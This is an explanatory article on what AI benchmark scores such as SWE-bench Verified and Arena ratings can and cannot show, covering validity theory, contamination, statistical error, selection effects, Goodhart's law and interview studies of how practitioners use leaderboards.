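# Benchmark gains and downstream evidence: how readers of AI leaderboards interpret scores, and how often reported improvements carry over

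## What a benchmark score is and what people conclude from it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many people use to compare models. Companies usually publish benchmark scores when they release a new language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write text and code). Engineers use those scores to choose a model, researchers to decide what to work on, and policy analysts to judge what AI can do.

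A benchmark score shows only how many of the tasks a model got right under one scoring rule and one set of conditions. Most readers want to know more than that, such as how the model would do on work it hasn't been tested on.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. This adoption separates a benchmark from any other test. A company's private test might contain better questions, but outsiders could not use it to compare one company's model with another's.

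### Phenomenon, task and metric

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) distinguishes three parts of a benchmark that are easy to confuse. The phenomenon is the ability people want to know about, the task is what the model has to do, and the metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number.

Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a model's final answer as correct only if it equals the stored answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K. It contains about 8,500 problems written by people, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and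 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly scores 90%.

Exact match checks only the final number, not the reasoning behind it, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. A model can also reason well but lose the mark because it misread an English sentence. A score of 90% on GSM8K therefore measures how often the model's final answers are correct on that task, and a reader needs a further argument to conclude that the model is good at multi-step reasoning.

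### Shared tests and leaderboards

The word "benchmark" came into AI from computer purchasing. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1960s and 1970s, buyers ran the same programs on several vendors' machines to decide which one to buy. The practice reached AI research because the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), having funded ambitious translation and vision projects that fell far short of their promises, needed a way to tell whether the field was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the agency's approach in the late 1980s, which combined a narrow problem, public data for building systems, and a score on data that the builders had not seen.

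This arrangement replaced arguments about whose approach was more promising with a comparison on the same items. According to Raji and colleagues, it also let speech and translation researchers, who had updated their results twice a year, check an idea every hour. Newcomers could join without first settling what counted as success, which *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists among the reasons the field grew. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) attributes much of the recent pace of AI to shared tests, data and code. A researcher can now rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change one thing, and see whether the score changes.

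The public face of a benchmark is usually a leaderboard, a table that ranks models. Most leaderboards rest on fixed questions with set answers, partly because such tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, observe. Their own website works differently. A visitor types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better answer, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site, now called Arena, converts the votes into ratings with a statistical model known as Bradley-Terry. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then

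P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal ratings mean an even chance, and on this scale a gap of 0.4 means A wins about 60% of the time. The software picks the ratings that best fit all the votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the rankings. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the table, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

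The questions come from real users and stay fresh, unlike those in a fixed test. But a rating only gives the chance that voters prefer one model's answer to another's, so it would be the same if both answers were usually wrong.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

SWE-bench Verified, a fixed programming test, became a standard entry in release announcements. It takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features there as "issues". A programmer who has a fix submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

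In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

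Some of these were unfair because the issue was too vague or the tests required something the issue didn't mention. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one separately (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). They rated the severity of problems with the issue's clarity and the tests' fairness from 0 to 3, and OpenAI removed any task that at least one developer rated 2 or higher. The final set has 500 tasks.

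One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that a function called kernS crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model receives this report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automated grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original human fix and passed after it. In this task, that group's test makes the same call to kernS and checks the result. The second group passed both before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken code that already worked. The model isn't shown the tests, and a task counts as resolved only if all of them pass. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

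A language model cannot open files by itself. It works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it search a project, edit code and run commands, so the score belongs to the model and the scaffold together. The benchmark's own site, SWE-bench, therefore keeps a full leaderboard for systems of every kind and a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing language models. Other conditions vary as well. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, without network access and with a cap on how much text the model may read and write, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page sets out. Two published scores for the same model can differ for reasons of this sort. (Auditors have also found faulty tests among the 500 tasks.)

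### Contamination

All 12 projects are public, including their old issues and fixes. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of public text and code, so a model may have been trained on the bug report it now has to solve, along with the human solution. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI compares it to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than classmates who saw nothing.

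Contamination can change rankings as well as raise scores. If two models have had unequal exposure to the test material, the weaker one can score higher because it "crammed better for the test", in the words of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. And if a company's new model has trained on more of the test material than its old one, part of the apparent progress comes from that extra preparation.

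### From "60%" to "my team will work faster"

Consider an engineering manager who reads that a coding system scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified. (The number is for illustration; the best published score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, according to OpenAI.) The manager concludes that the system will resolve 60% of the company's issues and that the team will work faster. Written out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

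1. The system resolved 300 of the 500 benchmark tasks.
2. It would resolve about 60% of new tasks of the same kind.
3. It would produce patches that pass the tests for about 60% of our issues.
4. It would resolve about 60% of our issues.
5. Our developers would spend less time on issues.
6. My team would work faster.

Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such inferences to the spans of a bridge. If one fails, the conclusion may fail too, even if the others are sound.

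For the score to carry over to new tasks of the same kind, the 500 tasks have to be a fair sample, the system must not have trained on them, and the manager has to run the same model in the same scaffold with the same limits. Even then, with 500 independent tasks, chance alone could move a score of 60% by about four points in either direction.

*Our issues.* The company's issues would have to resemble the benchmark's, and often they will not. Nearly half the benchmark's tasks come from the web framework Django (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Screeners thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and the screening favoured clearly written reports. The company's code may be private and in another language, and many of its issues may be one-line requests that only a colleague could explain.

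A difference in the mix of tasks can alone make a benchmark score a poor estimate of how a system will perform on other work. Suppose a system resolves 70% of small bugs and 20% of feature requests. At those rates, it scores 60% on a test with four bugs for every feature request, but resolves 45% of a backlog with equal numbers of each.

An issue counted as *resolved* is a finished job only if passing the tests is all the team requires. Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. A team also cares whether the next person can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions, and a maintainer may turn down a patch that passes every test. Most companies also lack a ready-made test for each new issue, so a developer has to judge whether the patch resolves it.

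*Less time on issues.* Let T be the time a developer needs to fix an issue by hand, c the time needed to brief the system and check its patch, and p the share of patches that are good. If the developer recognises every bad patch and starts again from nothing, the average time per issue is c + (1 − p)T. This is less than T only when c is less than pT. For a one-hour issue and a 60% success rate, briefing and checking must therefore take less than 36 minutes. If they take 20 minutes, the developer averages 44 minutes per issue, which is faster than working by hand. If they take 45 minutes, the average is 69 minutes, which is slower.

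The difficulty of the issues a system resolves also matters. Suppose six of ten issues take 15 minutes each and the other four take three hours each. A system that resolves only the six short ones scores 60%, but those issues account for about 11% of the total work time.

For the team to become faster, issues must take up enough of the week for the saving to show, and the saved hours must not be lost to delays elsewhere, such as in code review. If issues account for a quarter of the team's hours and the system cuts that time by a third, total hours fall by about 8%.

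### Three kinds of claim

The manager's belief that the system will resolve 60% of the company's issues is a **level claim**, that a model scoring X% on the benchmark will succeed about X% of the time at the real task. A manager choosing between two products relies on a **ranking claim**, that the model with the higher score is also better at the real task. A manager deciding whether to pay for a new version relies on a **gain claim**, that an improvement on the benchmark brings an improvement at the real task. Researchers say a benchmark result transfers when it carries over to new data, other tasks or actual use. A result can transfer in one of these senses without transferring in the others. Arena's ratings, for instance, don't give a success rate, so they can't support a level claim.

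Suppose two vendors, Alder and Birch, each sell an older and a newer coding system, and a team knows how many of its own issues each system would resolve. The numbers are invented.

| System | Benchmark score | Team's issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Alder 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Birch 1 | 45% | 45% |
| Birch 2 | 55% | 46% |

Both versions of Alder score 20 points higher on the benchmark than on this team's issues, so the level claim is false for both. The gain claim is true, because the ten-point gain on the benchmark matches a ten-point gain on the team's issues. Contamination could produce this pattern if both versions had trained on the same leaked tasks, since the leak would raise both benchmark scores by about the same amount.

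By contrast, the level claim is exactly right for Birch 1, but the upgrade to Birch 2 adds ten points on the benchmark and only one for the team. This might happen if the developers had tuned the new version to the test.

Whether the ranking claim holds depends on which systems the team compares. The newer version from each vendor is better than the older one, though only slightly in Birch's case. The ranking is wrong across vendors, because Alder 2 scores highest on the benchmark and Birch 1 scores lowest, yet Birch 1 would resolve more of the team's issues than either Alder system.

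## What measurement theory allows a score to show

Psychologists and educators have long studied what can be concluded from a test score, and AI researchers have borrowed their term "validity". It means the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score for a given use. Validity theory deals with whether a test measures the right thing, and statistics deals with how much chance could have affected the result. A claim about a model's level, ranking or gain can fail on either count.

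### Validity belongs to a claim

The same benchmark score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. People often ask whether a benchmark is valid, a question that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called naive in 1955. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

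When a system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, someone might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues call textbook accuracy a criterion, something a researcher can measure directly by giving the system the textbook questions. Expert-level reasoning is a construct, an abstract ability that nobody can measure directly. A claim about such reasoning needs far more evidence, because human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems barely test.

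Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a version of the same work written for policymakers, applies this to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer similar questions. But Anthropic, for instance, has described its Claude models as having "graduate-level reasoning", which is a claim about a construct.

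Some theorists reject the idea that validity depends on the claim. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute it targets exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in scores, however people use the results. This dispute matters little to someone choosing a product. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a buyer can use them for that purpose even if researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is.

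### Kinds of evidence for a claim

*Content validity* is whether the tasks represent everything the claim is about. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "general" ability cannot have adequate coverage. One of their examples is GLUE, a collection of tests for "general language understanding". Its designers informally surveyed colleagues, received about 30 proposals, and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing trouble, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. In every task in the final set, a model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences. A model that does well can handle a range of such tasks,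 but nobody chose them by first working out which skills make up language understanding and then sampling from those skills. Their other example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers treated as a test of visual recognition in general. About 45% of its images came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India.

Raji and colleagues argue that making such a collection bigger doesn't solve the problem, because there is no complete list of "everything" for it to approach. This argument is strong against labels like "language understanding", which have no agreed boundary. It is much weaker against SWE-bench Verified if people read its score narrowly, as a result on small fixes to popular Python projects. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks.

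In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) trace much of the trouble with AI evaluation to tests built without an explicit definition of what they should measure. Social scientists usually write that definition before they design a questionnaire, but AI researchers tend to go straight from a loose idea to a test, so they have no definition to check the test's coverage against.

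*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score predicts a separate outcome. The engineering manager could test it by running several coding systems on the company's own issues and checking whether those with higher benchmark scores resolved more. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats performance in real deployment as the outcome that matters for predictive validity. Evidence of this kind is the most directly relevant to a purchase, but also the most expensive to collect.

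A benchmark can reliably separate weak models from strong ones and still be a poor guide to choosing among the best. Suppose benchmark scores and outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none, across models whose scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. Among only the leading models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation would be about 0.2 if the underlying relationship is unchanged.

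Without outcome data, researchers can still compare tests with each other. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted these ideas to compare how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. One benchmark, BBQ, is meant to detect social bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

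Such comparisons can mislead in both directions. Two tests may agree because both use multiple choice, or because larger models do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that statistical methods for extracting "capabilities" from many benchmark scores often recovered little more than model size. Weak agreement doesn't prove a test is bad, either. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that don't have to rise and fall together.

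### How far chance can move a score

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designers could have used, and with a different selection the same model would have scored a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones. The standard error is then the typical distance between the observed score and the score the model would get on the whole supply. For a model that gets a share p of n tasks right,

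standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. To halve the interval, the designers would need four times as many tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times larger. Tasks from the same software project may be related in a similar way. The interval also leaves out contamination and any mismatch between the benchmark and a company's own work, so it is a lower limit on the uncertainty of a level claim.

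For a ranking claim, the difference between two models matters more than either score. If both models attempted the same tasks, the tasks that both solved and the tasks that both failed don't separate them. Let b be the number that only model A solved and c the number that only model B solved. Then

A's lead = (b − c) / n

standard error of the lead = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose A alone solves 30 of the 500 tasks and B alone solves 20. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(50 − 0.2) / 500, or about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 points in B's favour to 4.8 in A's. The lead is some evidence that A is better, but chance could easily have produced it.

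Testing both models on the same tasks still makes the estimated difference between them much more precise. If the scores were 80% and 78% and the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points instead of 1.4. But the paired calculation requires each model's result on each task, and many developers publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that task-by-task results also reveal flaws in a test's content.

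The invented pair agrees more closely than most real pairs do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified and other tests, and found that the standard error of a lead is usually about the same as that of a single score. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that standard error is 1.8 points, which corresponds to about 80 tasks that only one of the two systems solves. A lead would then have to reach about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

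Part of this error comes from the models themselves, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Developers can reduce that part by running the test several times and averaging. In one of Wang's comparisons, two versions of a model in training differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. After averaging over five successive saved copies of each, the gap was 3.5 standard errors. Averaging cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks, however. (Only about one in six of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any estimate of uncertainty or ran a statistical test.)

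### Reporting the best of many variants

These formulas apply when someone decides to report a score before seeing it. Developers often build several variants of a model and publish the best result, which is likely to have benefited from luck.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%, on 500 tasks and reports the highest score. If the variants' errors are independent, that score will on average be nearly 83%, which is about 2.75 points, or 1.54 standard errors, above the true rate. If the previous model was equally good but was tested only once, the new one will on average appear almost 3 points better. With fifty variants, the expected excess is about 4 points.

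Variants that take the same test share some of their luck. An easy selection of tasks lifts all ten scores together and favors none of them, so only the luck that differs between variants contributes to the excess. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Wang's rule implies a correlation of about one half, which reduces the excess from 2.75 points to 1.9. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examines companies' private testing of variants on Arena, estimates the effect with a simpler formula, σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error and N the number of variants. This formula gives an upper limit, which for ten variants is 3.8 points here.

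Real differences between the variants also reduce the excess. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the excess is largest when all the candidates are equally good. When one candidate is clearly better than the rest, luck has less effect on which comes first.

A public leaderboard produces the same effect without anyone choosing what to report, because its top row shows the highest of many scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this "winner's curse" on SWE-bench Verified, whose leaderboard then listed 173 systems. They drew about 270 tasks at random from the benchmark's 500, allowing repeats, and ranked all the systems again on that set. They did this 5,000 times, measured how far the winner's score on each set exceeded the same system's score on all 500 tasks, and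 scaled the result to the full test.

Two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because selection had also inflated each previous leader's score, but it suggests that many announced records were too small to mean much. The data were insufficient to rank the 13 systems in the leading group against one another.

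A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the best variant on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't help by itself, because the excess comes from luck, not leaked answers.

### Why gains shrink

Now consider gain claims. Suppose researchers have measured a number of models both on a benchmark and on an outcome that people care about, such as the share of a company's issues resolved. The best straight-line forecast of how much the outcome changes with the score is

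expected change in outcome = r × (SD of outcome / SD of benchmark) × change in benchmark score,

where r is the correlation between the two and SD is the standard deviation across models.

To see why the gain usually shrinks, suppose each benchmark score is the sum of real skill, which also determines the outcome, and unrelated test skill, such as familiarity with the benchmark's format, which doesn't help anywhere else. If real skill has a standard deviation of 8 points across models and test skill one of 6, the benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10, because the squares add up (64 + 36 = 100), and r is 0.8. When one model scores ten points higher than another, the formula gives an expected advantage of 0.8 × (8/10) × 10, or 6.4 points, on the outcome, and the other 3.6 points are test skill.

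If the outcome varied much more between models than the benchmark did, a gain of ten raw points on the benchmark might go with a gain of fifteen on the outcome. Measured in standard deviations, though, the expected gain on the outcome is always smaller than the gain on the benchmark, unless the two are perfectly correlated.

Luck, like test skill, can make a measured gain larger than the real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates this effect for automated systems that try many changes to a model and keep the one that scores best. If half of the variation in measured effects is real and half is noise, a change that scores four points above the average candidate is on average only two points better. A harmful change can also look like an improvement. If a change lowers true performance by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point,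 the change will seem to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured gain will average about half a point.

### Goodhart's law

The formula describes differences between existing models. It can't reliably predict what happens when a developer sets out to raise the score, because the result depends on how the developer raises it. In the example, ten extra points of real skill would improve the outcome by ten points, but ten extra points of test skill would not improve it. The forecast of 6.4 is an average over the mixture of skills in the models that the researchers happened to measure, and the next model may have a different mixture.

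In the invented figures for Alder and Birch, benchmark scores and resolved issues are almost uncorrelated across the four systems. The formula forecasts that a ten-point benchmark upgrade will raise resolved issues by 0.2 points, but Alder's upgrade raised them by ten points and Birch's by one.

Goodhart's law is the general name for this problem. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Test skill is often easier to produce than real skill. A developer can tune the scaffold to the benchmark's 12 software projects, or train on large numbers of tasks in exactly its format, and both will raise the score faster than they make the system more useful. If developers do this to different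 degrees, the correlation between score and real skill weakens across all systems. In the example, doubling the spread of test skill from 6 to 12 points cuts the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.55, and the expected benefit of a ten-point lead from 6.4 points to about 3.

Benchmarks can also distort what a whole field works on. Raji and colleagues recount how chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching deep trees of possible moves. This method won games, but researchers gave less attention to other problems and methods. Raji and colleagues also mention that the Chinese company Baidu cheated by breaking the rules on ImageNet and used the result in its marketing.

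A developer who improves a model's programming to raise its score on SWE-bench Verified may well make the model better at programming in general. Salaudeen and colleagues note that training methods which raise scores on several benchmarks have also tended to help on new tasks. This makes sense because skill specific to one benchmark should do little to raise scores on an unrelated one. A gain across many different tests is therefore better evidence of general improvement than a gain of the same size on the test the developer was targeting.

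### One ranking, many users

Even a perfectly accurate ranking might not identify the best model for a particular user. Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky made this argument in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020), using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy ignores their size, speed and price, which matter to the people who run them. It also mostly rewards new records, whereas a practitioner may gain more from a small model that matches last year's record at a fraction of the price.

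Suppose model A completes 85% of tasks at $1.00 per attempt, and model B completes 80% at $0.10 per attempt. If a completed task is worth v dollars to a user, A is the better choice only when 0.05v is more than the extra $0.90 per attempt, so v must exceed $18. A law firm and a company that sorts customer emails could therefore rightly choose different models based on the same accurate scores.

Users also differ in how much an error matters to them. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's remark that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but anyone planning to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. A ranking by average score across both tasks would not serve either user well.

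Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards report practical figures such as model size, energy use and response time, so that users can weigh them. Their recommendation matters most when models have similar scores but very different prices. It matters less when one model is at least as good as its rivals in every respect, because no user would then have a reason to choose a rival.

### Underclaiming

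Critics of benchmarks can make the opposite mistake and understate what models can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language model researcher Samuel Bowman warned that researchers trying to counter hype were publishing false or misleading claims about the technology's limits. Some cited the failures of old models as though the best current ones shared them. Others relied on test sets whose makers had picked questions because a particular model got them wrong. A low score on such a set partly reflects how the questions were picked, much as a high score partly reflects selection when a developer reports the best of ten variants.

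Bowman thought these errors did practical harm. Researchers who wrongly dismiss a system lose credibility when they later warn about real faults, and people who underestimate AI will be less prepared for its effects.

Under validity theory, "models cannot reason" is a claim about a construct and needs as much support as "models can reason". A model may fail a task because the instructions were unclear or because the automated grader rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format. Likewise, the 2-point lead with a standard error of 1.4 doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the data are compatible with a lead of more than 4 points as well as with no difference. As Salaudeen and colleagues stress, a benchmark that cannot support a sweeping claim may still support a narrower one. Olympiad results, for example, are good evidence that a system can solve hard mathematics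 problems, even though they don't establish human-level reasoning.

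## How practitioners and researchers read benchmark tables: interviews, surveys and experiments

Validity theory and statistics limit what a reader can justifiably conclude from a score. Researchers have studied what readers actually conclude in two ways. Some use interviews and surveys to ask people how they choose models, which records what people say they do. Others run experiments in which people learn something about a model and then decide how far to rely on it. These experiments record behaviour, but the participants have mostly been members of the public doing small tasks, and few of them choose models for a living.

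### Low scores count for more than high ones

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The group included PhD students, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

In all three fields, people used benchmark scores to judge relative differences, such as whether a new version of a model beat the old one or whether an added feature had helped. Few took a score as a measure of how well a model would do a job. One engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for comparing two people with different builds. If that is right, a benchmark can support a claim that a model has improved from one version to the next without supporting a claim about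 how different models rank.

Bad results also influenced decisions more than good ones. One interviewee called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another described working late when a score fell shortly before a release and colleagues had to find out why. A high score was rarely enough on its own, because people who built products wanted further tests before they released a model to users.

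This can be sound reasoning. Suppose 30 of 100 candidate models would suit a job, and 27 of those 30 reach some threshold on a benchmark, as do 35 of the 70 unsuitable ones. A model that misses the threshold has a 3 in 38 chance of being suitable, or about 8%. A model that reaches it has a 27 in 62 chance, or about 44%, which is higher than the initial 30% but still means the model is more likely to be unsuitable than suitable.

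The interviewees disagreed about when a better score was enough. In academia, it was often enough by itself. One researcher said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark, and another said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher". An academic who claims only that a new method outperforms earlier ones on a shared test does not need the improvement to carry over beyond that test.

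People who worked on products needed benchmark results to carry over to real use. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. A research scientist who worked on safety features grew "very nervous" when colleagues proposed launching a product because of its benchmark results, which suggests that some companies come close to doing so. For policy work, relative scores were of little use. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone cause serious harm learns little from hearing that it is less capable than another model.

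An engineer who built benchmarks for particular industries gave an example of how hard an absolute score is to interpret. If several models score between 70% and 80% on a test of legal work, a law firm might rely on them now or wait until they reach 95% or 99%. But if people score about 60% on the same test, the models are already doing very well. Several interviewees therefore wanted benchmarks to report human results alongside the models' scores.

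Interviewees were more satisfied with benchmarks that closely matched how the models would be used. Those who worked on speech recognition were content because the standard metric, the share of words a system gets wrong, is close to what users care about. A PhD student working on medical models said multiple-choice questions had not reflected how the models did in clinical settings. Some interviewees had built private benchmarks from their own data. One company had given up on automated tests and inspected its models' output by hand.

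Hardy and colleagues also counted how often each theme came up, and the counts suggest that interviewees relied on scores more than some of the quotations imply. They labelled ten passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and only two as describing a result that made no difference. One talkative person could account for several passages, and some of the decisions may have been small, such as whether to look for a bug. Still, scores seem to have affected a good deal of everyday work, even where people denied that scores decided anything important.

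Hardy and colleagues recruited interviewees by approaching known experts, asking them to recommend others, and posting invitations on LinkedIn and X, so the sample was not random. Sixteen of the 19 interviewees were men, and few had rejected benchmarks altogether. Hardy and colleagues also warn that people in interviews may want to appear competent. For AI experts, that may well involve sounding sceptical about benchmarks.

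### Distrust and use among computer scientists

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, focusing on leaderboards. They recruited participants through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by recommendation. Three worked on natural language processing (NLP, the field that produces most language model benchmarks), two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. Five were PhD students, one a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers.

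All eight participants distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough filter, which is the paradox the title refers to. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a starting guess about which models are worth trying.

A few regular users probably do keep using leaderboards they distrust, but the interviews don't show that this is nearly universal. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and anyone who had never looked at a ranking can't have kept using it despite distrust. In Sadeghi and colleagues' count of themes, six participants expressed such scepticism and three used leaderboards as a filter.

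Seven of the eight participants relied mainly on other people's advice. One estimated that 90% of model choices came from recommendations. Participants trusted colleagues most, then independent testers, then the companies that sell models. Many tried models themselves, and once they found one that was good enough, they tended to keep it for later projects. Seven participants wanted leaderboards to show prices.

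A colleague's recommendation may still rest on a leaderboard that the colleague has read. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, that anyone who picks an AI coding assistant depends on a leaderboard score, even if they never open the leaderboard. This is plausible, but the interviews can't test it, because nobody traced the colleagues' advice to its source.

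All eight participants preferred leaderboards based on users' votes to those based on fixed tests. They thought real users' questions were closer to their own work and the results easier to understand. One said of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%". The interviewers had shown participants a short visual comparison of the two designs, so the preference was a first impression for those new to leaderboards. Five participants knew that people can manipulate the votes, and one brought up Meta's private testing before the release of its Llama 4 models.

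The pressure to use top-ranked models differed by field. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best models available, while those in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy felt no such pressure. Reviewers had asked one participant why a paper didn't use larger models, though no academic budget would have covered them. Researchers who include the top-ranked model to satisfy a reviewer may not trust the ranking.

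Interviews with eight people can show that an attitude exists, but not how common it is. Even if the eight had been a random sample of computer scientists, a result of seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. One researcher, who already knew some of the participants, did all the interviewing and coding. Sadeghi and colleagues sent each participant a summary to correct, which guards against misquotation but not against flattering accounts of how they work. Trials of developers who use AI tools have found that people can also be honestly mistaken about their own work.

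### What company buyers report

Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers (CIOs), who oversee their companies' technology, as finding that external benchmark scores have become "a routine input to model selection". The description matches *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. It covered executives in 15 industries and also drew on conversations with more than two dozen buyers.

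They report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks as "an initial filter". One executive told them, "we definitely look at the external benchmarks. But you still need to assess yourself." The article also mentions internal tests, sets of questions with known answers, and developer feedback as parts of the process. Its text doesn't give the percentage of buyers who look at external scores. Its example of an external benchmark is the vote-based Arena, whereas Ganhotra's essay is about coding tests.

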